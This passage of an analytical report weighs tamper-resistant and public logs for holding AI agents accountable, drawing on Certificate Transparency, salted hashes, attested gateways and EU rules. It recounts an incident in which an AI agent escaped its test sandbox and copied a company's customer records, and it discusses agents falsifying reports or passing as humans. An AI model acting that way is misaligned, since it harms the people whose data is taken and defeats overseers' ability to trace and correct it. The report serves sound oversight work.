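A software log is more useful for the gateway, which is ordinary code. Suppose the log and the hardware show that the gateway was running a build that refuses any payment above $10,000 without a manager's approval. The auditor then knows, without seeing any payments, that the rule applied to every payment through that gateway.

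### What a log cannot prove

A tamper-resistant log protects an entry once it is made, but it doesn't show that the entry was true or that every action was recorded.

An agent can easily make a false entry, such as a report that it phoned the supplier when it hadn't, and the log would preserve it. Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer". PunkGo has the same limit. An agent runs commands outside PunkGo's kernel and then reports the results. The kernel checks that the report has the right format but not that the command ran or that the output exists. Zhang compares this to Certificate Transparency and argues that a permanent record of who claimed what, and when, still helps to settle disputes. Zhang is right that the record helps, since a company can't change its account once it learns what the other side knows. But logging works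 better for certificates, because a certificate is itself the dangerous object, while an entry about a payment only describes the payment.

Missing entries are harder to notice. Zhang lists completeness among PunkGo's guarantees, but that guarantee covers only allowed, within-budget actions that an agent submits to the kernel. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of Agent Flight Recorder. Numbering the entries reveals whether someone later removed one, but it doesn't reveal actions that never reached the recorder, because those were never numbered.

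To find missing entries, an auditor needs a second source. If a company left 1% of its payments out of the log, checking 300 random payments from its bank statements would expose at least one omission with a probability of

1 − 0.99^300

or about 95%. But if it hid a single payment among 10,000, the same check would find it only 3% of the time. For payments, software can compare every line of the statement with the log. For an agent's emails or phone calls, there may be no equivalent of a bank statement.

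### Adding evidence from outside the log

One remedy is to have the other party sign too. Mih describes a companion draft in which both sides of an action sign separate records of it and each holds proof of what the other signed. For the invoice, the bank would be the better second signer because it knows the amount and the receiving account and has little reason to lie for the company. The supplier's signature is worth less because an impostor posing as the supplier would willingly sign for $50,000. Neither the bank nor the supplier knows what the model read or whether a manager approved. Many services don't sign anything, and one that already has what it wants may refuse to.

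Another remedy is to make the gateway record what it observes instead of what the agent reports. Mih's draft has a field that marks this difference, so an auditor can give less weight to an agent's unsupported claims. The remedy works if the agent can act only through the gateway. For example, an agent can't pay without the gateway if only the gateway holds the bank credentials, but it can if it also has a web browser and a company card. A single recorded call can also hide many actions, such as when an agent runs a script that sends fifty emails. The operator also controls the gateway and could switch off or falsify the recording.

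Secure hardware addresses this last problem. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement containing a hash of its code, a step called remote attestation. An auditor can compare that hash with the hash of a published build of the gateway, and no longer has to take the operator's word that the recording was on. Zhang leaves this for future work, as do Bindschaedler and colleagues. Remote attestation has weaknesses, such as the risk of a stolen attestation key. The measurement also has to come from the hardware itself, whereas *Agent Trust Infrastructure* relies on reports from the machine that runs the agent, which an intruder who controls that machine can falsify. An individual IETF draft, *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems*, adds that proof that a system was trustworthy at one moment doesn't show that it carried out a particular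 action.

The table tests these remedies on four problems with the invoice payment, assuming that the log itself is sound.

| Problem | The bank signs | A gateway records | An attested gateway records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports a payment it never made | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| The operator makes the gateway record a false amount | Exposed | Missed | Exposed |
| The agent pays from an account the gateway doesn't control | Exposed only if that account's bank signs too | Missed | Missed |
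| The invoice is fraudulent | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Combining the remedies closes more gaps than using any one alone. If the bank credentials existed only inside the protected hardware, and the gateway there released a payment only after getting a receipt, every payment made with those credentials would have a log entry. The bank could also refuse any instruction that lacks a receipt, just as browsers reject certificates without log timestamps. Birkholz and colleagues give similar advice for signed statements in general, because an issuer can otherwise choose which ones to register. These measures would cover only the agent's payments through that bank.

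Nothing in the table would expose the fraudulent invoice, because every log entry about it would be accurate. The entries would still help the insurer by showing that the bank details had changed, which documents the agent had read, and what the manager saw before approving.

### Why a hash does not hide an amount

The designs rely on hashes to keep sensitive details out of the log. Nobody can reverse SHA-256, but someone can guess the input and check whether its hash matches. Suppose an entry contains H(amount) and a competitor wants to know what the company paid. There are only 100 million possible amounts up to $1 million, counted in cents. A laptop that computes five million hashes a second would try them all in 20 seconds.

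Hashing several fields together gives only limited protection. If the competitor has to guess the amount, which of 1,000 suppliers received it and on which day of the year, there are about 3.65 × 10^13 combinations. A powerful graphics card can compute around ten billion hashes a second, so it could try them all in about an hour. Someone who already knows the supplier and the date only has to guess the amount.

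The solution is to add a salt, a long random number r, before hashing:

h = H(r ‖ amount)

The company stores r privately with the record. If r has 128 bits, the competitor has about 3.4 × 10^38 salts to try for each amount, which would take the same graphics card around 10^21 years. To prove the amount to an auditor, the company reveals r and the amount, and the auditor recomputes h. The company can't claim to have paid a different amount, because finding another salt and amount with the same hash is infeasible.

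Each field needs its own salt. If fields shared a salt, an auditor who learned it to check the amount could also use it to test guesses about the bank account or the approver's name. Using new salts for every entry also hides whether two payments were equal, which unsalted hashes would reveal.

Agent Trust Infrastructure stores a plain hash of each tool's arguments, so anyone who can read its log could test guesses about payments. Mih's main draft also uses plain hashes for the request and the answer. A bank's answer probably contains a reference number that is hard to guess, but a payment request may not. A companion draft provides salted hashes for individual fields and adds decoys so that a reader can't tell how many fields the company has withheld.

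Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each full record with a separate key, so the company can open three records for an auditor without exposing the other 997. But the hash in the log is computed from the unencrypted record, so anyone who can see that hash can test guesses about what the record contains. Guessing is harder when a full record contains much more than an amount, as it does in practice, and the blockchain shows only the hash for a whole batch. The tool's name and the time of each action remain readable in the log entries, and those alone could reveal how often the company makes payments.

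Salts also let a company erase a record's contents when the log's entries can't be deleted. The company destroys the salt and the full record, leaving only a meaningless hash in the log. If the record is encrypted instead, the company has to destroy every key that could recover it. Agent Flight Recorder generates the keys for individual records from a batch key, so a deleted record key can be generated again while the batch key survives. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether such deletion satisfies European data protection law depends on the circumstances. Deletion can also be abused, because a company that wants to hide a payment can claim to have lost the salt. The log would still show that an entry existed, and the auditor could ask the bank about the payment.

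## Whether public logs could make AI agents accountable

Logs of agents' actions can use the same hashes and proofs as Certificate Transparency (CT). But certificate logs hold authorities to account largely because of six conditions that have little to do with mathematics:

1. Browsers refuse certificates that lack log timestamps.
2. Only a few dozen authorities and a handful of log operators have to comply.
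3. Certificates are public anyway, because a website sends its certificate to every visitor.
4. A domain's owner can recognise a wrong entry.
5. The owner is also a likely victim, so it has a reason to look.
6. Browser makers can expel an authority that misbehaves.

### How agents' actions compare with certificates

A certificate has no use until someone's software accepts it, so the software can require log timestamps first. Most programs other than browsers don't require them, and Certificate Transparency protects those programs much less. Most of an agent's actions take effect without anyone's acceptance. An email, for example, arrives whether or not a log recorded it. But some actions, such as payments, contracts and new credentials, need another party's consent. A bank could refuse an agent's payment without a receipt from a log, and a service could refuse to issue an access key without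 one.

The bank or service first has to know that it is dealing with an agent. Employees' personal agents can get into work applications with ordinary passwords, API keys and delegated logins, while staying outside the consoles that companies use to manage agents, according to The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026). An operator could avoid a rule that covers only agents by letting its agent pass as a person. The bank could instead require a receipt for every large transfer from a program, whether or not an agent sent it.

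Browser makers can read the audits of several dozen certificate authorities, but nobody can supervise everyone who runs an agent. The duty to supervise could fall on the few companies that many agents have to go through, such as banks, card networks and cloud providers. An operator can avoid the cloud provider by running an open model on its own machine, but the operator still needs a bank to pay an invoice.

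Publishing a certificate reveals little that visitors can't already see, apart from the names of internal servers, but publishing an agent's actions would reveal which suppliers a company pays or which clinic a person has booked. Salted hashes hide these details, but they also hide an entry from the party it affects. If the log contains a plain hash of "supplier.com", the supplier can find the entry by hashing its own name, and so can any competitor that guesses the name, whereas a secret salt prevents both from finding it.

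The operator could attach to the log entry a short notice encrypted with the affected company's public key, using a method that doesn't reveal whose key it is. The company would then try its private key on every entry. At about 50 microseconds per attempt, one processor core would get through 5 million entries in about four minutes, but 10 billion would take nearly six days.

A supplier knows which certificates it ordered, so it can spot a false one by comparing the log with its own records. Payments are harder to judge because an entry for $50,000 sent to an impostor looks the same as one for $50,000 sent to the supplier, and a reader would need the contract and the invoice to tell them apart. Software can detect some faults without those documents, such as a payment made without prior approval or two payments for the same invoice, but it can't detect a bad decision that followed every rule.

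The comparison works best when an agent acts in somebody else's name. If the agent signs a contract as the supplier or gets a new access key for the supplier's account, the supplier knows whether it authorised this, just as it knows whether it ordered a certificate.

For the $50,000 invoice, the most useful public entry may therefore be the supplier's bank details rather than the payment. A log could link each company's registration number to the accounts where it accepts money. The payment agent would take the supplier's number from the contract and refuse to pay any account not listed under it. The supplier would get an alert whenever someone added an account under its number. An impostor with a look-alike domain would still need an entry under the real supplier's number. Somebody would have to check that each new entry came from the company, and a careless checker would be as dangerous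 as a careless certificate authority. Account numbers already appear on invoices, so publishing them would reveal less private information than publishing payments, but it would help fraudsters write more convincing invoices.

An agent's mistakes often harm its own operator, which can check its own records. Outsiders need a public log more, but they may not know that an agent has affected them. Even with public certificate logs, where domain owners know which name to search for, it is unclear how many look.

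Removal from browsers hurts a certificate authority because it can't easily return. An agent's operator can return under a new name within minutes, since some registries charge only a few cents for an identity. Expulsion would have to apply to something slow or expensive to replace, such as a registered company, a bank account or a merchant's contract with a card network. Logs are also weaker evidence of fault for agents than for certificate authorities. An authority's signature on a false certificate shows that the authority or its key was at fault, but an accurate log entry about a bad payment may not show whether the operator, the model's developer or the fraudster was to blame.

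### The WorkOS incident

WorkOS sells login and identity software. On 25 October 2026 an AI agent got into an internal tool that WorkOS staff used to look up customers' accounts. On 30 October the agent copied records in bulk, including names, email addresses, phone numbers, account histories, and excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations. WorkOS discovered this only after the copying had ended, when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system.

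WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), appeared on 2 November. It reported that an AI-assisted attack framework had automated the search for weaknesses, but did not identify who was behind it. Two days later, Arghire (2026) covered the case alongside other hacks in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*.

Then a security researcher contacted WorkOS and accepted responsibility. The researcher had been running cybersecurity tests with the ARTEX framework when the agent escaped its isolated environment. Between 3 and 5 November, the researcher supplied request details, timestamps and traces of the agent's activity. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the company and an independent forensics firm matched these with WorkOS's logs. CircleID points out that WorkOS did not find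 the owner itself, and that the agent carried nothing to identify who was responsible for it.

Identifying the tool would not have shown who was using it. Zorz reported in *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) that ARTEX began as a product for security testers but became a common tool for attackers within three months.

WorkOS blames four gaps in its own protections. The tool was open to the internet, accepted a predictable credential meant for local development, and had no rate limit on requests, and the company's monitoring missed the first five days. The next table compares what an identity requirement for agents, a private log kept by the researcher, and a public log might each have changed.

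| | Identity requirement | Private log | Public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the agent out on 25 October | Yes, if the tool enforces it | No | No |
| Warns someone before 30 October | Yes, if WorkOS watches for refused requests | Yes, if the researcher is watching | Yes, if entries name WorkOS and it is watching |
| Identifies the owner without a confession | Yes, if the agent presents a valid identity | No | Yes, if entries name the operator |
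| Proves that no copy of the data remains | No | No | No |

Only the identity requirement could have kept the agent out. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* simulated this kind of intrusion. With no defence except the model's own refusals, an outside agent without credentials failed in 20% of attempts. When the software required every request to carry a key, the agent failed every time. But a strong ordinary password would also have kept this agent out of the WorkOS tool. The tool should already have been unreachable from the internet and should have rejected the developers' credential, and a company that forgets those checks on an old tool could easily forget an identity check for agents too.

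An escaped agent may not present its identity either. If the researcher's gateway had signed the agent's requests, any that bypassed the gateway would have been unsigned. WorkOS could have refused them, but it still wouldn't have known whose agent sent them.

Private records showed who was responsible once the researcher came forward. WorkOS's logs couldn't identify the researcher by themselves, but the researcher's evidence was convincing because it matched them. A tamper-resistant log on the researcher's side would have made it harder to leave anything out of the confession, and an alert from it might have revealed the escape on 25 October. The log would not have forced the researcher to contact WorkOS.

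A public log could have warned WorkOS five days earlier, but only if it had recorded the agent's actions after it escaped, when recording is likely to fail. The researcher's internet connection would have been a better place to record than the agent's own software, because the agent needed a connection to reach WorkOS. However, until 30 October, a log entry naming WorkOS could have led other attackers to an exposed tool with a guessable credential.

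None of these measures could confirm that the data is gone. WorkOS relies on the researcher's statement that nobody else received it and that no copy remains. A log can show that someone ran a deletion command, but not that there was only one copy.

### Public logs against private ones

A company that investigates itself can choose which records to show. With a public log, a customer or a journalist could check the company's account without asking permission, and the company couldn't rewrite past entries once other people had copies. A private log offers less protection against a dishonest operator, who may be able to rebuild it, as an administrator can with PunkGo's log.

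Public logs can also reveal patterns that no single company sees. Suppose an agent tries the same guessable credential twice at each of 300 companies. Two failed logins are not unusual, but a shared log would show 600 from one operator. The benefit is smaller for payments, because a fraudster's bank can already see that 300 companies have paid the same new account.

However, making logs public has serious drawbacks. Even if entries omit names and amounts, their number shows how busy a company is, and a burst of new contracts could reveal a deal before it is announced. Auditors want entries for blocked actions, but those would show attackers which rules a company has and which attempts came closest to succeeding.

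A million agents that each take 10,000 actions a day would also produce 10 billion log entries a day, more than 900 times the number of certificates that all authorities issued per day in mid-2025. The proofs would stay small, but someone would still have to read the entries, and the monitors that read certificate logs have already missed some certificates.

Another objection is that criminals will ignore the rule, so it will burden only honest operators. This is largely true of attackers who use ARTEX to break into systems, since they don't ask anyone's consent. The objection is weaker where a bank refuses unlogged payments, because the criminal must then make an entry too. The entry won't necessarily prevent the crime, but it can help find victims, as the certificate logs did after the country-domain hijacks.

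Some of the benefits don't require the whole public to read the log. A company could open its full records only to auditors who must keep them confidential. If audits are rare, though, penalties must be heavy to deter anyone. For a company that has a 2% chance of an audit in a given year and gains $50,000 by hiding something, hiding it is profitable on average unless the penalty is at least $2.5 million, even if an audit would always find it. Auditors also make mistakes, as they did with eMudhra's keys.

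A company could also keep its log private and publish only a fingerprint, the root hash of its Merkle tree. If a million companies each published a 32-byte hash every hour, the total would be 768 megabytes a day before signatures, less than 1% of the daily data in the certificate logs. A court or an insurer that later asked for the records could check them against the published fingerprint. Outsiders would learn almost nothing from the hash, so they couldn't discover wrongdoing by themselves. A dishonest company could leave payments out of the log, or keep two logs under different names and show whichever looked better. Allowing only one registered log per legal entity would make it harder to keep two.

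The remaining reply is to log only serious acts, such as payments above a certain size, contracts and new credentials. If a million agents each performed five such acts a day, the log would grow by 5 million entries a day, about half the number of certificates issued daily in mid-2025. As with spending limits, the payment threshold would have to apply to the total for each payee. Such a log would still have missed the agent at WorkOS, which paid nobody, signed nothing and used an existing credential. Logging an agent's first login to any new service would have covered that case, but it would also add many more entries.

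Companies could combine these replies by publishing fingerprints of every record, showing full records only to auditors, and making public entries for acts in another party's name. For most actions, outsiders would then know only that some record existed at a certain time, which is much less than Certificate Transparency offers.

### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act will require logs, but it doesn't require anyone to publish them. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the records have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

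The duty to log applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include the logging rules.

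One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By late October 2026, the standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Companies will therefore have a duty to meet, but there is no agreed European format for meeting it yet.

Companies that use a high-risk system will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months and cooperate with the authorities, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* reproduces a matching six-month rule for providers. Six months could be too short for a dispute over an invoice. None of these articles requires hashes, signatures or an outside copy, so a company could comply with an ordinary log that its administrators can edit.

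Many agents will fall outside these rules. Annex III doesn't list paying suppliers, so the payment agent probably doesn't count as high-risk. The Act's definition of a deployer, the party that uses an AI system, also excludes people who use one for personal, non-professional activities. Zhang adds that the logging rule assumes a provider with a central server, but someone who runs an agent at home may be its provider, user and overseer at once.

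International recommendations set higher standards for records, but they are voluntary. In May 2026 Singapore hosted a scientific meeting on AI safety that led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under one of them, auditability, authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a task. Developers should record the agent's inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, while the companies that deploy it should protect the log and make tampering detectable. This is close to the designs for tamper-resistant logs, except that Agent Flight Recorder leaves out the model's reasoning. The log would be open only to authorised parties, not the public, so it too would be private.

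### Who could enforce a logging rule

Chrome could enforce CT because it stood between websites and their visitors and could reject a certificate before any harm occurred. Payment networks are in a similar position. There are few of them, they work across borders, and they can cut off a merchant that breaks their rules. They could also introduce a requirement gradually, as Chrome did by starting with the most strictly checked certificates. For example, a network could first require log receipts for agents' payments above $10,000.

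Some payment systems already require verifiable evidence from agents, but of a narrower kind. Google's Agent Payments Protocol relies on signed mandates. Visa uses payment credentials to verify agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026), which reported a new version of Visa's agent wallet, Visa CLI, in November. A credential can show that an agent may use an account, and a mandate can show what it may buy, but neither shows which invoice the agent read or whether the bank details on it had changed the day before.

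The card networks also have commercial reasons to want control. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026) argues that, as agents begin to make purchases, controlling the transaction matters more than controlling the interface. Sataua describes payment companies as racing to shape AI shopping. A logging rule from one network could keep out fraudsters, but also agents that use a rival's payment system. The card networks couldn't impose the rule on a $50,000 bank transfer, so the banks would have to adopt it themselves.

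Large platforms could require logs of actions other than payments. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests, and Cloudflare offers websites a way to check such signatures. A platform could go further and admit only agents whose operators publish fingerprints of their logs. Operators might then disguise their agents as people, but the platform could discourage this by offering compliant agents benefits such as faster access or fewer tests to prove that a visitor is human.

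An insurer could make tamper-resistant records a condition of covering losses caused by agents. Based on projections for Agent Flight Recorder, these records can cost only a few dollars per 100,000 actions. If good records saved the insurer $25 a year per customer in doubtful claims, it could pass on part of that as a discount, and both sides would gain. Insurance would do little about operators that don't buy it, who may be the most careless.

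Courts can order a company to hand over its records, and in many countries they can hold missing evidence against the party that destroyed it. A published fingerprint of a log would strengthen this power, because the company couldn't deny that the log had existed. But a lawsuit requires a defendant, and WorkOS had nobody to sue until the researcher came forward.

States can impose duties on companies that no bank, platform or insurer supervises, and they can punish people who falsify records. But their rules stop at the border, and an agent can run in one country and act in another. A state that could read every log entry would learn what people's agents buy, book and read, so any law that requires logs should also limit who may open them and for what reasons.
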